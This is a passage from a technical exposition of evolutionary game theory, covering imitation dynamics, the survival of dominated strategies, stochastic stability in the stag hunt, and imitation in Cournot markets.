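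Let $x$ be the share of heads among matchers and $y$ the share among mismatchers. Agents copy only within their own population. If a fraction $h$ of them revise in each round after one observation, then

$$\begin{aligned}
x' &= x + h\,x(1-x)(2y-1)\\
y' &= y + h\,y(1-y)(1-2x)
\end{aligned}$$

In continuous time, the replicator dynamics keep the product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ constant, so the shares follow a closed loop around the equilibrium. In discrete time, each step follows a straight line while the loop curves, so it ends slightly outside the loop. Close to the equilibrium, every round multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+h^2/4}$, where $h$ is the fraction of agents who revise each round. Hofbauer shows in *Game Dynamics* that, in general, an equilibrium that a continuous dynamic circles without approaching becomes unstable in discrete time for every step size. A small deviation doubles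 in about six rounds if everybody revises every round, and in about 55,000 rounds if 1% do.

In *Sophisticated Imitation in Cyclic Games*, Hofbauer and Schlag (2000) found that when agents observe more than one other agent, the equilibrium remains unstable, but under a suitable imitation rule play cycles closely around it in the long run. Their 1998 working paper states that when few individuals receive information in each round, long-run play is close to the Nash equilibrium if and only if the sample is larger than one.

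The two-observation equation explains why. Each population now has its own factor, $2$ minus its average payoff, and the two average payoffs always add up to one. The population that is losing therefore adjusts faster. Suppose 70% of both populations show heads. The matchers earn 0.58 on average and the mismatchers 0.42, so the factors are 1.42 and 1.58. The matchers are moving further from an even split, because heads pays them more, while the mismatchers are moving back towards one. This is true all the way around the loop: the losing population is always the one on its way back. In continuous time this gives

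$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\bigl[x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\bigr] = (2x-1)^2(2y-1)^2$$

The right side is never negative, and the product is largest at the equilibrium, so the shares spiral inwards.

In discrete time, this inward pull opposes the outward drift caused by taking steps. Near the equilibrium the drift is stronger, because the pull depends on the fourth power of the distance and is extremely weak there. Further out the pull is stronger, so the shares settle into a cycle where the two balance. For small cycles, the distance from the equilibrium is about $1.06\sqrt{h}$. If 1% of agents revise per round, each share swings about 11 percentage points either side of one half. With ten observations, considered one at a time, the swing falls to about 7 points, and further observations hardly reduce it. Having fewer agents revise at once reduces the swing more. If only 0.1% revise per round, two observations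 keep it to about 3 points.

### Larger samples and risk

So far, the risky strategy in the example has had a higher expected payoff than the safe one. If it instead wins only 20% of the time, its expected payoff is 0.2, below the safe strategy's 0.3. The table shows the risky strategy's long-run share in a large population that starts evenly split between the two.

| Rule | Role models observed | Risky strategy wins 40% of the time | Risky strategy wins 20% of the time |
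|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the best | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Imitate the best | 2 | 71% | 0% |
| Imitate the best | 10 | 100% | 95% |
| Imitate the best average | 10 | 71% | 31% |
| Copy in proportion to payoff, one role model at a time | Any number | 100% | 0% |

With ten observations, agents who imitate the best adopt the risky strategy almost unanimously, even though it is the worse one, and their average payoff falls to about 0.2. A sample of eleven results usually includes a win, and agents copy the winner however many others lost. They also ignore the size of the win. If a win paid 0.31 instead of 1, the risky strategy would average only 0.06, and 95% of the population would still use it. *Imitation and luck* (Offerman and Schotter, 2009) reports a laboratory effect in this direction, in which people who could sample others' results looked more risk seeking than people who couldn't.

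Averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When few agents use a strategy, a sample of eleven contains only one or two of them, so the average for that strategy is almost as noisy as a single payoff. A rare strategy with a 20% chance of winning still spreads until it is common enough for samples to include several of its failures.

These rules therefore give rare strategies an advantage unrelated to their expected payoffs. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) points out that monotone imitative dynamics, including the replicator dynamics, favor neither rare nor common strategies, but that other reasonable imitation rules do. The advantage of being rare can be large enough to keep a strictly dominated strategy in use, as it does in the table.

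Even full information may not prevent imitation from lowering expected payoffs when agents affect one another's payoffs. Ania considers a finite group, such as the firms in an oligopoly, in which each agent sees everyone's actions and payoffs, and payoffs involve no luck. She proves that a rule can avoid lowering an entrant's expected payoff in every such game only if agents never switch after getting more than the lowest possible payoff. Any other rule prescribes a switch that leads to the lowest payoff in some game.

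A role model's payoff can be a poor guide because copying changes the situation in which it was earned. Suppose two of four firms sell a niche product and earn more than the two that sell the standard one. If a third firm copies them, the niche has three sellers, and the firm has not observed what three sellers earn. In a large population with random meetings, one agent's switch hardly changes anyone's payoff, so the role model's payoff is a much better guide.

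## Does copying the better strategy lead to equilibrium?

Copying stops once everybody in use of some strategy does equally well, and this can happen in states that are not equilibria. Suppose that agents meet in random pairs, and each gets 1 if the other uses a different strategy and 0 otherwise. If a share $x$ of them use A, then A pays $1-x$ and B pays $x$, and the replicator equation becomes

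$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(1-2x)$$

The share of agents using A stops changing at 0, ½ and 1, but only the even split is a Nash equilibrium. When all agents use B, they earn nothing. An agent who switched to A would earn 1, but none switch because there is no A-user to copy.

### Rest points and equilibria

A *rest point* is a state in which the shares do not change. Under the replicator dynamics, this happens when all strategies in use have the same payoff, because each then earns the average. This is true at every Nash equilibrium, so every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. But a rest point may not be a Nash equilibrium, because a strategy that nobody uses could earn more than those in use.

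A rest point that isn't a Nash equilibrium is unstable, because a small disturbance can move the population away from it. If an unused strategy would earn 0.3 more than the average, its share grows at about 30% per unit of time once a few agents use it. A stable rest point therefore has to be a Nash equilibrium. So does any state that a population converges to after starting with all strategies in use. If a strategy that dies out earned more than average in that state, its share would grow as the population got close to the state, rather than shrink to zero.

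None of this guarantees that the population converges. In the game of the two standards, the mixture with one third B-users is an equilibrium, but any disturbance drives the population away from it. In matching pennies, the shares circle the equilibrium without approaching it. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, cite proofs that no reasonable evolutionary dynamic converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. They therefore consider the weaker requirement that agents give up strictly dominated strategies.

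### Why dominated strategies disappear

The replicator dynamics pass this test. Suppose strategy $j$ strictly dominates strategy $i$. Payoffs change continuously with the shares, so $j$'s lead has a smallest value $c > 0$ over all population states. If both strategies are in use at the start, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j} = (\pi_i - \bar{\pi}) - (\pi_j - \bar{\pi}) = \pi_i - \pi_j \le -c$$

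The ratio $x_i/x_j$ therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. Since $x_j$ cannot exceed one, $x_i$ goes to zero, even if the other shares never converge.

In the earlier example of agents who can help each other, helping always lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.2. The ratio of helpers to non-helpers therefore decays exponentially at a rate of 0.2, so it takes about 46 units of time to go from 99% helpers to 1%.

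Akin proved this result for the replicator dynamics in 1980. Nachbar, and later Samuelson and Zhang, extended it to monotone dynamics, where the same proof works with growth rates in place of payoffs. Viossat (2011) surveys this literature.

A strategy can also be worse than a mixture of others without being worse than any single one of them. The replicator dynamics eliminate such a strategy too, because one can replace $\ln x_j$ in the proof with a weighted average of logarithms. Monotone dynamics do not always do so, as Björnerstedt's example of the bank showed. In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) identify the condition that matters as convex monotonicity, which requires that whenever a mixture earns more than a single strategy, the mixture's average growth rate is also higher. If growth rates depend only on current payoffs and violate this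 condition, a strictly dominated strategy survives in some game.

The aspiration rule illustrates the difference. Suppose that low aspirations are common, with $F(\pi) = \sqrt{\pi}$. An even mixture of strategies with payoffs 0 and 1 has an average payoff of 0.5, and half its users are satisfied. A strategy with payoff 0.45 satisfies 67% of its users, so it grows faster even though its payoff is lower. With $F(\pi) = \pi^2$, that strategy would satisfy only 20%, and the mixture would grow faster.

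### When copying favors rare or common strategies

The proof requires the worse strategy to have the lower growth rate regardless of what share of the population plays each strategy. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that this condition easily fails under rules that are still purely imitative. Their agents respond to payoffs in the usual way but may meet several others before deciding which strategy to consider.

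In one of their protocols, an agent who meets a user of its own strategy tries again, since it already knows how that strategy performs. Suppose it tries at most twice and then copies at a rate equal to the other strategy's payoff. Let strategy 1 always pay $u_1$ and strategy 2 always pay a smaller amount $u_2$. A user of strategy 1 finds a user of strategy 2 with probability $x_2(1+x_1)$, and the log-ratio now changes at the rate

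$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_2}{x_1} = (1+x_1)\,u_2 - (1+x_2)\,u_1$$

The shares no longer cancel, because users of a common strategy mostly meet each other, so they get more second tries and switch more often. When strategy 2 is rare, the right side is close to $2u_2 - u_1$, so strategy 2 recovers if its payoff is more than half that of the better strategy. A strategy whose payoff is always 20% lower ends up with a third of the population, and one whose payoff is a third lower ends up with a fifth. With up to $m$ tries, a strategy survives if its payoff is more than $1/m$ of the better one.

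Other protocols favor common strategies. Suppose an agent meets two others and switches only if both use the other strategy, at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff. The log-ratio $\ln(x_2/x_1)$ then changes at the rate $x_2u_2 - x_1u_1$. A strategy with a 20% lower payoff takes over if it starts with more than 56% of the population.

In both examples, the population can settle in a stable state that isn't a Nash equilibrium. This can happen only if agents sometimes copy a strategy with a lower payoff than their own. If they switch only to strategies with higher payoffs, nobody moves from the better of two strategies to the worse, so the worse one dies out.

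That safeguard fails with more strategies. Suppose rock-paper-scissors also has a twin of scissors that always pays slightly less. When paper is common, both kinds of scissors beat it, and paper users may switch to either. If the protocol favors rare strategies, the twin gains more than its share of these users whenever it is rare, which can make up for the users it loses to ordinary scissors. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that in suitable four-strategy games, close to half the population can keep using a dominated strategy indefinitely. If the protocol favors common strategies instead, almost everybody can keep using the dominated strategy, provided that it starts out more common than the strategy that dominates it.

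The proof uses an unusual game and a disadvantage that may have to be tiny. But in simulations, a twin of scissors also survives in rock-paper-scissors when a win has a payoff of 1, a loss has a payoff of −2, and the twin's payoff is 0.04 or 0.08 lower than that of scissors.

### When some agents choose without copying

Hofbauer and Sandholm break the proof in another way, by letting agents adopt strategies that they haven't seen anyone use. Their theorem covers every dynamic that meets four conditions:

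- Growth rates change continuously with payoffs and shares.
- Payoffs and growth rates are positively correlated whenever the shares are changing.
- The population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria.
- Away from equilibrium, an unused strategy that is a best reply gains users.

For every dynamic that satisfies all four conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. Pure copying violates the last two conditions, but a population that mostly copies and occasionally chooses directly can satisfy all four.

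To see which step fails, take two strategies $i$ and $j$ with identical payoffs. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of their shares stays constant. Now let agents also pick strategies at random from a full list and switch at a rate proportional to the payoff gain. If each of the two strategies gains users in this way at the rate $a$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j} = a\left(\frac{1}{x_i} - \frac{1}{x_j}\right)$$

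As $x_i$ approaches zero, the right side grows without limit, so a small payoff disadvantage cannot eliminate strategy $i$ as long as $a$ stays positive. But $a$ stays positive only while some agents earn less than strategy $i$ does. If the population settles at an equilibrium, no agents earn less, and the dominated strategy disappears. It can therefore survive only in a game where the strategies' shares keep changing.

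A strategy that does slightly worse than another can survive with only a small amount of direct choice. Hofbauer and Sandholm give direct choice a weight of one tenth and the replicator dynamics nine tenths, in a rock-paper-scissors game where the loss from losing is slightly larger than the gain from winning. When they add an exact twin of scissors, almost every path leads to a cycle in which scissors and its twin have equal shares. If the twin is then made slightly worse, the cycle shifts a little and the twin survives.

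The twin can survive with a substantial disadvantage if all agents choose strategies directly. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss, its share repeatedly reached at least 10% when its payoff was up to 0.31 below that of scissors, and at least 1% when the gap was up to 0.66. These limits fall to 0.14 and 0.22 if agents compare a strategy's payoff with the population average instead of their own payoff. Comparing with their own payoff raises the limits because agents who are doing poorly are easier to attract to a mediocre strategy.

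Direct choice removes the rest points that are not equilibria, but it also means that agents keep adopting dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that an agent who recognizes a dominated strategy will avoid it, but they doubt that agents in large games know enough payoffs to recognize one. Large games are also where people are most likely to rely on simple rules.

### When everyone revises at once

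So far, agents have revised a few at a time. If they all use pairwise proportional imitation in rounds, the game from the start of this section gives

$$x' = x + \delta\,x(1-x)(1-2x)$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the population moves in one round. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by $1 - \delta/2$. For $\delta$ below 2, the population approaches the even split without overshooting. Between 2 and 4 it overshoots by less each time, and above 4 the overshooting grows until the shares alternate between two values. At $\delta = 5$ these are 28% and 72%.

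At $\delta = 8$ the movement is chaotic, because substituting $1-2x = \cos\theta$ turns the equation into $1-2x' = \cos 3\theta$, so each round triples the angle and any small difference in it. Two populations that start with 40% and 40.1% A-users have 1% and 82% A-users after nine rounds.

In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare this model with two others that also approach the replicator dynamics as the steps shrink. One is a biological model, with $x_i' = x_i(1+\delta\pi_i)/(1+\delta\bar{\pi})$. The other is the exponential weights algorithm from machine learning, in which $x_i'$ is proportional to $x_i e^{\delta\pi_i}$. They apply all three to two-strategy games in which each strategy does better when fewer agents use it. All three converge for small steps, and the table shows what happens for large ones.

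| Model | Behavior with large steps |
|---|---|
| Biological reproduction | Always converges |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | Converges if A's equilibrium share is below 1/3 or above 2/3; otherwise the equilibrium becomes unstable, with proven chaos if the share is between about 44% and 56% |
| Exponential weights | Alternates between two states if the equilibrium is an even split; otherwise becomes chaotic |

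The biological model converges because it divides by average growth. In the example, each round multiplies a small deviation by $1/(1+\delta/2)$, which is positive and below one for every $\delta$.

*Chaos* here means that there is an uncountable set of starting states, any two of which lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* shows that a modified pairwise proportional rule, in which users of A and users of B respond to payoff differences with different strengths, is enough to produce chaos in every game of this type. But the set of chaotic starting states may be too small to notice, and the population can still settle at the equilibrium from many others. A further version of the rule, in which agents' responses stop growing once the payoff gap passes a certain size, also makes the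 equilibrium unstable.

### Are such large steps possible?

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos require only that the shares stay between 0 and 1, which in the example allows any $\delta$ up to 8. That limit is too high for agents who meet one role model per round. At $\delta = 8$ with 25% A-users, every B-user switches to A under the equation, although only a quarter of them have met an A-user. A B-user who met one would have to copy it with a "probability" of $8 \times 0.5 = 4$.

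The 2024 paper keeps each agent's total chance of switching below one, but that total combines the chance of meeting a role model with the chance of copying it, so the copying probability alone can exceed one. In the paper's illustration with an equilibrium share of 40%, the implied copying probability reaches 10.

To be a probability, $\delta$ times the payoff gap can't exceed 1. The gap in the example can be as large as 1, so $\delta$ is at most 1. The distance from the equilibrium then shrinks by up to half each round, and the population doesn't overshoot. The same bound rules out overshooting near the equilibrium in every game that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study. Their instability result for imitation therefore doesn't apply to agents who meet one role model per round and copy strictly in proportion to the payoff gap.

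Larger steps can still describe real behavior, but only under different assumptions. Agents might respond strongly to small gaps and copy for certain once a gap is large enough. If the probability of copying is five times the gap, capped at one, the shares in the example move irregularly between 36% and 64%, and no state or repeating cycle is stable. Payoffs that change sharply as the shares change have a similar effect. With strictly proportional copying, an even split becomes unstable if one more percentage point of users lowers a strategy's payoff by over 8% of the largest possible gap, as might happen on a road that jams abruptly.

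Another possibility is that agents revise at different times but rely on outdated payoffs from the last published report. The gap they respond to is then constant between reports, so the odds of A grow exponentially, by a factor of $e^{\delta(1-2x)}$ from one report to the next. This is the exponential weights model, which has no upper limit on $\delta$. If agents copy with a probability equal to the reported gap, $\delta$ is the average number of times each agent revises between reports. The even split becomes unstable when $\delta$ exceeds four, and at five the share of A swings between about 14% and 86%.

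The 2024 paper mentions companies that all change their policies at the end of the year, after annual reports. Spreading out their decisions would help only if they also had newer figures to act on. When payoffs are up to date, having only a random fifth of agents revise in each round reduces the effective $\delta$ to a fifth of its value.

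## Does copying select the efficient or the risk-dominant equilibrium?

As in the game of the two standards, copiers may settle on an equilibrium that gives everyone a lower payoff than another equilibrium would. The usual example is the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| | Other agent hunts stag | Other agent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
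| Payoff from hunting stag | 4 | 0 |
| Payoff from hunting hare | 3 | 3 |

If a share $x$ of the population hunts stag, stag pays $4x$ on average and hare pays 3, so the replicator equation is

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(4x-3)$$

Stag hunting spreads only if more than 3/4 of the population already hunts stag. If 70% hunt stag, they earn 2.8 on average and gradually copy the hare hunters, until everyone hunts hare and earns 3. All-stag is the *efficient equilibrium*, the one that pays everyone most. All-hare is the *risk-dominant equilibrium*, because hare pays 3 and stag only 2 when half the population uses each strategy. The two criteria didn't conflict in the game of the two standards, where all-B was both efficient and risk-dominant.

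### Counting mistakes

Under the replicator dynamics, the initial shares permanently determine the outcome. If agents in a finite population occasionally experiment, which this literature treats as a mistake, the population moves back and forth between the two equilibria.

Suppose each agent makes a mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per period. The probability that $k$ given agents all make one in the same period is $\varepsilon^k$, so an equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave lasts far longer. A state is *stochastically stable* if the fraction of time the population spends there does not go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. With two equilibria, the stochastically stable one is usually the one that takes more mistakes to leave.

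Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analyzed a finite population in which the more successful strategy gains users and mistakes never stop. In their model every agent in effect plays against every other agent. With $z$ stag hunters among $N$ agents, hunting stag therefore pays $4(z-1)/(N-1)$, which is more than 3 if

$$z > \frac{3N+1}{4}$$

With 100 agents, stag hunters do better than hare hunters once there are at least 76 of them, so the population needs 76 mistakes to leave all-hare but only 25 to leave all-stag. The ratio of time spent at all-stag to time spent at all-hare is therefore roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{51}$, and the population almost always hunts hare when mistakes are rare. How fast agents switch doesn't affect these counts, because a population that has crossed the threshold needs no further mistakes. In the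 small-mutation calculation for the Fermi rule, a population of 100 agents with $\beta = 0.1$ also favors hare, spending about 24,000 times as long at all-hare as at all-stag.

The same result holds without copying. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), agents choose the best reply to incomplete information about past play, and occasionally make mistakes. Suppose an agent sees ten past choices. If the population has always hunted stag, three mistakes in that sample are enough to make hare the best reply, but if it has always hunted hare, it takes eight to make stag the best reply. Hunting hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium, again takes more mistakes to leave.

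As with the rankings under the Fermi rule, the long run may be too distant to matter. Suppose that in every period all agents adopt whichever strategy did better in the last one, except that each makes a mistake with probability 5%. With 10 agents, the three simultaneous mistakes that end stag hunting occur about once in 87 periods, while the eight needed to restore it occur about once in 620 million. With 100 agents, even the easier move, from stag to hare, takes about 55 billion periods on average, so a large population that starts at all-stag will in practice stay there. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Ellison (1993) with pointing out that the wait for such a move can be extremely long.

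The count also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996) proved that suitable mistake rates can select any state that is stable without mistakes. For example, suppose agents are more careful while stag is ahead, making mistakes with probability $\varepsilon^4$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The 25 mistakes needed to leave all-stag then have a joint probability of order $\varepsilon^{100}$. This is smaller than $\varepsilon^{76}$, the order for leaving all-hare, so the population ends up hunting stag.

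### Two stag hunters who happen to meet

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, changed how agents meet and obtained the efficient equilibrium. In their model, each agent meets one random partner per period, and the strategy whose users actually earned more on average then gains users.

Suppose all 100 agents hunt hare and two of them switch to stag by mistake. The two meet each other with probability 1/99. If they do, each earns 4 while everyone else earns 3. If all agents then adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff, the whole population hunts stag in the next period.

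In the opposite direction, suppose one agent in a stag-hunting population switches to hare. It earns 3 and its partner earns nothing, but the other 98 agents earn 4, so stag hunters still average about 3.96. Nobody copies the hare hunter. Even if $k$ hare hunters all happen to meet stag hunters, the stag hunters' average falls below 3 only if

$$\frac{4(N-2k)}{N-k} < 3, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k > \frac{N}{5}$$

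With 100 agents, it therefore takes 21 mistakes to move the population from all hunting stag to all hunting hare, but only two to move it back. The switch to stag also happens fairly quickly. If agents make mistakes 1% of the time and all revise at once, a hare-hunting population switches to stag about once in 530 periods. Robson and Vega-Redondo likewise found relatively fast convergence in their model.

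The result holds only if the population is large enough. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows that in very small populations the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable even with random pairing. In a group of four, a single hare hunter leaves one of the three stag hunters with nothing, so stag hunters average 2.67 and the group may switch to hare. If a successful stag hunt paid 3.1 instead of 4, the same would be true of groups of up to 30.

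### Luck and the speed of revision

In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, stag spreads from a few users because a lucky pairing makes it look better than it is. One lucky period is enough if everyone revises at once, but if agents revise one at a time, lucky pairings have to recur while stag is still uncommon.

In this game the difficulty appears when there are three stag hunters. At least one of them must meet a hare hunter, so their average payoff is at most 2.67, and it takes another mistake to reach four stag hunters. Moving from hare to stag then takes three mistakes, while moving back takes 21, so stag is still stochastically stable as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero in a population of fixed size.

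But luck becomes much rarer as the number of stag hunters rises. With 20 stag hunters among 100 agents, at least 16 of the 20 must meet each other for stag to come out ahead, which has a probability of about two in a million. If agents make mistakes 1% of the time, the next stag hunter is far more likely to appear by mistake than through successful copying. The population therefore needs mistakes to take it most of the way from all hare to the threshold of 3/4 stag hunters, whereas leaving all stag requires only a quarter of the agents to switch by mistake.

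Miękisz proves that when agents revise one at a time and mistakes have a small but fixed probability, a large enough population almost always hunts hare. The outcome depends on which limit is taken first, rare mistakes or a large population. If the population is fixed and mistakes become ever rarer, they eventually become much less common than lucky pairings, and the population hunts stag. If the mistake rate is fixed and the population grows, lucky pairings become rarer than mistakes, and the population hunts hare. Playing many partners before revising has the same effect as a larger population, since both bring average payoffs close to their expected values.

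A prediction for an actual population therefore requires its size and mistake rate. Knowing that agents meet at random and rarely experiment isn't enough.

### Which results agents compare

Whether random pairing favors stag also depends on the copying rule. Robson and Vega-Redondo's agents respond to the average result of each strategy. Under pairwise proportional imitation, each agent instead compares its own latest result with that of one random role model. A stag hunter that has just met the only hare hunter earned 0 and may see that the hare hunter earned 3. If it copies, there are two hare hunters, and each may meet another stag hunter that then copies. A single mistake can therefore end stag hunting, although the lone hare hunter will usually switch back first. A single stag hunter among hare hunters always earns 0, so nobody copies it, and leaving all-hare takes at least two mistakes.

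The table gives the counts for 100 agents. In the rows with one random partner, many agents can revise in the same period.

| Who agents meet | What they respond to | Mistakes to leave all-stag | Mistakes to leave all-hare | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Average payoff of each strategy | 25 | 76 | Hare |
| One random partner | Best reply to ten past choices | 3 | 8 | Hare |
| One random partner | Average payoff of each strategy | 21 | 2 | Stag |
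| One random partner | Highest single payoff | 50 | 2 | Stag |
| One random partner | Own payoff and one role model's | 1 | 2 | Hare |

Under "imitate the best", which responds to the highest single payoff, hare can spread only if no two stag hunters meet, which requires at least 50 hare hunters. The bias towards lucky results that led agents to adopt bad gambles in the earlier example now helps the population reach the efficient equilibrium. An agent who chooses a best reply isn't misled by luck, so it won't switch to stag when only two of the 100 agents hunt stag.

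### Neighbors

Mistakes can spread much faster when agents interact locally. Suppose 100 agents stand in a circle, each hunts with its two neighbors in turn, and they revise one at a time by choosing the best reply. An agent with one hare-hunting neighbor earns 2 on average from stag and 3 from hare, so it hunts hare. If one agent in an all-stag circle switches to hare by mistake, and a neighbor revises before it does, the two adjacent hare hunters have no reason to switch back. Their neighbors then switch one after another until the whole circle hunts hare. The wait for this to happen doesn't grow exponentially with the population.

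Copying can spread stag hunting instead of hare hunting if agents see further than they interact. Suppose each agent sees two others on each side, and all agents simultaneously copy whichever one they see with the highest average payoff. Three adjacent stag hunters in a hare-hunting circle earn 2, 4 and 2. The hare hunter at each end of the group sees the middle one earning 4 and switches to stag, so the group grows by one agent at each end every period. Leaving all-stag would take mistakes by about a third of the circle, because any three adjacent stag hunters who remained would spread stag hunting again.

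If the agents could see only their immediate neighbors, the hare hunter at the edge would see a stag hunter earning 2 and keep hunting hare. The group of stag hunters would then neither grow nor shrink.

### Copying the most profitable firm

Responding to relative success can help everyone in the stag hunt, but it can leave all the firms in a competing group with no profit. Under *Cournot competition*, firms choose how much of an identical good to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that copy the output of the most profitable firm in the market and occasionally make mistakes. If all firms have the same costs, the only stochastically stable state is the competitive outcome, in which the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

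Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) use a simple case with three firms, where profit per unit is 120 minus total output.

| Output of each firm | Profit per unit | Profit of each firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | Highest joint profit |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | Nash equilibrium |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | Competitive outcome |

Suppose three firms each produce 30 units and earn 900. If one raises its output to 35, profit per unit falls from 30 to 25, so that firm earns 875 and its rivals earn 750 each. The firm earns less than before but more than its rivals, so they copy it, and each firm then earns 525.

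This happens because every firm has the same profit per unit. When that profit is positive, the largest producer earns the most, and the others copy it. If firms produce so much that they lose money on every unit, the smallest producer loses the least, and the others copy that one. Only a common output of 40 persists after a single firm's mistake, and from any other common output, one firm's switch to 40 is enough to move the market there.

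At the competitive outcome, a firm that cut its output to 20 would earn 400 instead of nothing. But its two rivals would earn 800 each, so the firm would go back to copying them. Copiers of the most profitable rival respond to relative profit, and in a small market a firm can improve its relative position by harming its rivals more than itself. (Buyers benefit from the low price, so the outcome is bad only for the firms.)

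*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the theorem to a broader class of games, including common-resource games and contests in which people spend money to win a prize.

The theorem holds only if firms have equal costs. Apesteguia and colleagues give one firm a fixed advantage, such as a bonus of 50 per period. If this firm cuts its output from 40 to 39.5, it earns 19.75 from sales plus the bonus, or 69.75, while its rivals earn 20. The rivals attribute its success to the lower output and copy that output. A series of such cuts can take the market down to the output with the highest joint profit, and a series of increases can take it back. However small the cost difference, every common output is stochastically stable if firms can adjust in small enough steps. In simulations of 60 periods, the advantage raised profits by more than 35%. In the laboratory,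 however, people stayed far more competitive than the Nash equilibrium with or without the bonus.

### When an opponent can exploit an imitator

An imitator who ends up with low profits may still do no worse than its rivals. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) ask in *Unbeatable Imitation* how far an opponent can get ahead of an imitator in a two-player game repeated forever. The imitator copies the opponent's last action if that action earned strictly more than its own, and otherwise repeats its own. The opponent knows this rule, plans ahead without limit and tries to maximize the total difference between its payoffs and the imitator's.

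In rock-paper-scissors, the imitator copies the opponent's previous action, so the opponent wins every round by choosing whatever beats that action. Duersch and colleagues prove that in games with finitely many actions, the opponent's lead can grow without limit only if the game contains a cycle of this kind, meaning a set of actions in which every action earns less than some other action in the set when the two meet.

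Cournot competition between two firms has no such cycle. If profit per unit is again 120 minus total output, an opponent producing $x$ earns more than an imitator producing $y$ by

$$(x-y)(120-x-y) = x(120-x) - y(120-y)$$

When the imitator copies $x$, the first term in this period becomes the term subtracted in the next. Over any series of successful moves, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total lead depends only on the imitator's first and last outputs. An imitator that starts at 40 can fall behind by at most $3600 - 3200 = 400$ in total, however long the game lasts. At that point it produces the competitive output of 60, and the opponent cannot extend its lead.

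The imitator can even earn more than an opponent who always chooses the most profitable reply. If the imitator produces 60, the opponent's best reply is to produce 30. The opponent then earns 900 per period and the imitator earns 1,800, so the imitator has no reason to change.

In every symmetric game with two strategies, the opponent's total lead over the imitator is at most the largest payoff difference possible in one round. In the stag hunt this is 3. An opponent can gain this lead by hunting hare while the imitator hunts stag, but the imitator then copies it, and both earn 3 from then on. An opponent that prefers to cooperate can't get the imitator to return to stag. If it hunts stag, it earns 0 while the imitator earns 3, so the imitator keeps hunting hare.

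## Why can copying not bring in a strategy that nobody uses?

An imitator can switch to a strategy only after observing somebody who uses it. If an agent looks at up to $m$ random others each time it revises, the chance that at least one of them uses strategy $i$ is at most $m x_i$. Let agents revise at most $R$ times per unit of time. The inflow to $i$ is then at most $mRx_i$, whatever the payoffs, so

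$$\dot{x}_i \le mR\,x_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_i(t) \le x_i(0)\,e^{mRt}$$

If a strategy's share starts at zero, the right side of the equation stays zero and the strategy never appears. This is the *non-innovation property* of copying. Agents can't introduce the strategy by looking at more role models or revising more often, because both only multiply a share of zero.

Since users of $i$ leave at a rate of at most $R$, the share also stays above $x_i(0)\,e^{-Rt}$. So in the equation, a strategy that starts with some users never disappears completely. In a finite population, it disappears when its last user switches, and copying alone cannot bring it back.

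### A stable state without the best strategy

Suppose agents meet in random pairs and choose among three strategies:

| | Other agent uses A | Other agent uses B | Other agent uses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to an A-user | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Payoff to a B-user | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Payoff to a C-user | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If nobody uses C, the replicator dynamics lead to an even split between A and B, where everyone earns 0.5. An agent who switched to C would earn 0.8, but there is no C-user to copy. The state also looks like an equilibrium, because if some agents moved from A to B, B-users would earn less than A-users and the population would return to the even split. The instability would show only if someone started using C.

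### Three ways to bring a strategy in

One possibility is that agents make mistakes when they copy. Let them imitate success, copying a role model at a rate equal to its payoff, and let $Q_{ji}$ be the probability that an agent who tries to copy strategy $j$ ends up with $i$. Agents attempt to copy at the rate $\sum_j x_j\pi_j = \bar{\pi}$, so strategy $i$ loses $x_i\bar{\pi}$ and gains whatever copies turn out as $i$:

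$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j x_j\,\pi_j\,Q_{ji} \;-\; x_i\,\bar{\pi}$$

This is the *replicator-mutator equation*. In biology, $Q_{ji}$ is the probability that a parent using $j$ has offspring using $i$. Without errors the equation reduces to the replicator dynamics. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of copies turn into a random one of the $n$ strategies, it becomes

$$\dot{x}_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,x_i(\pi_i-\bar{\pi}) + \varepsilon\bar{\pi}\Bigl(\frac1n - x_i\Bigr)$$

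An unused strategy now gains users at the rate $\varepsilon\bar{\pi}/n$. Many models replace $\varepsilon\bar{\pi}$ with a constant rate of experimentation, as Gale and colleagues did with their $\delta$. The difference matters under pairwise proportional imitation because everyone has the same expected payoff at the even split. Agents who compare expected payoffs therefore never copy there, so they can't introduce C by miscopying. Only experimentation that doesn't depend on copying can introduce it.

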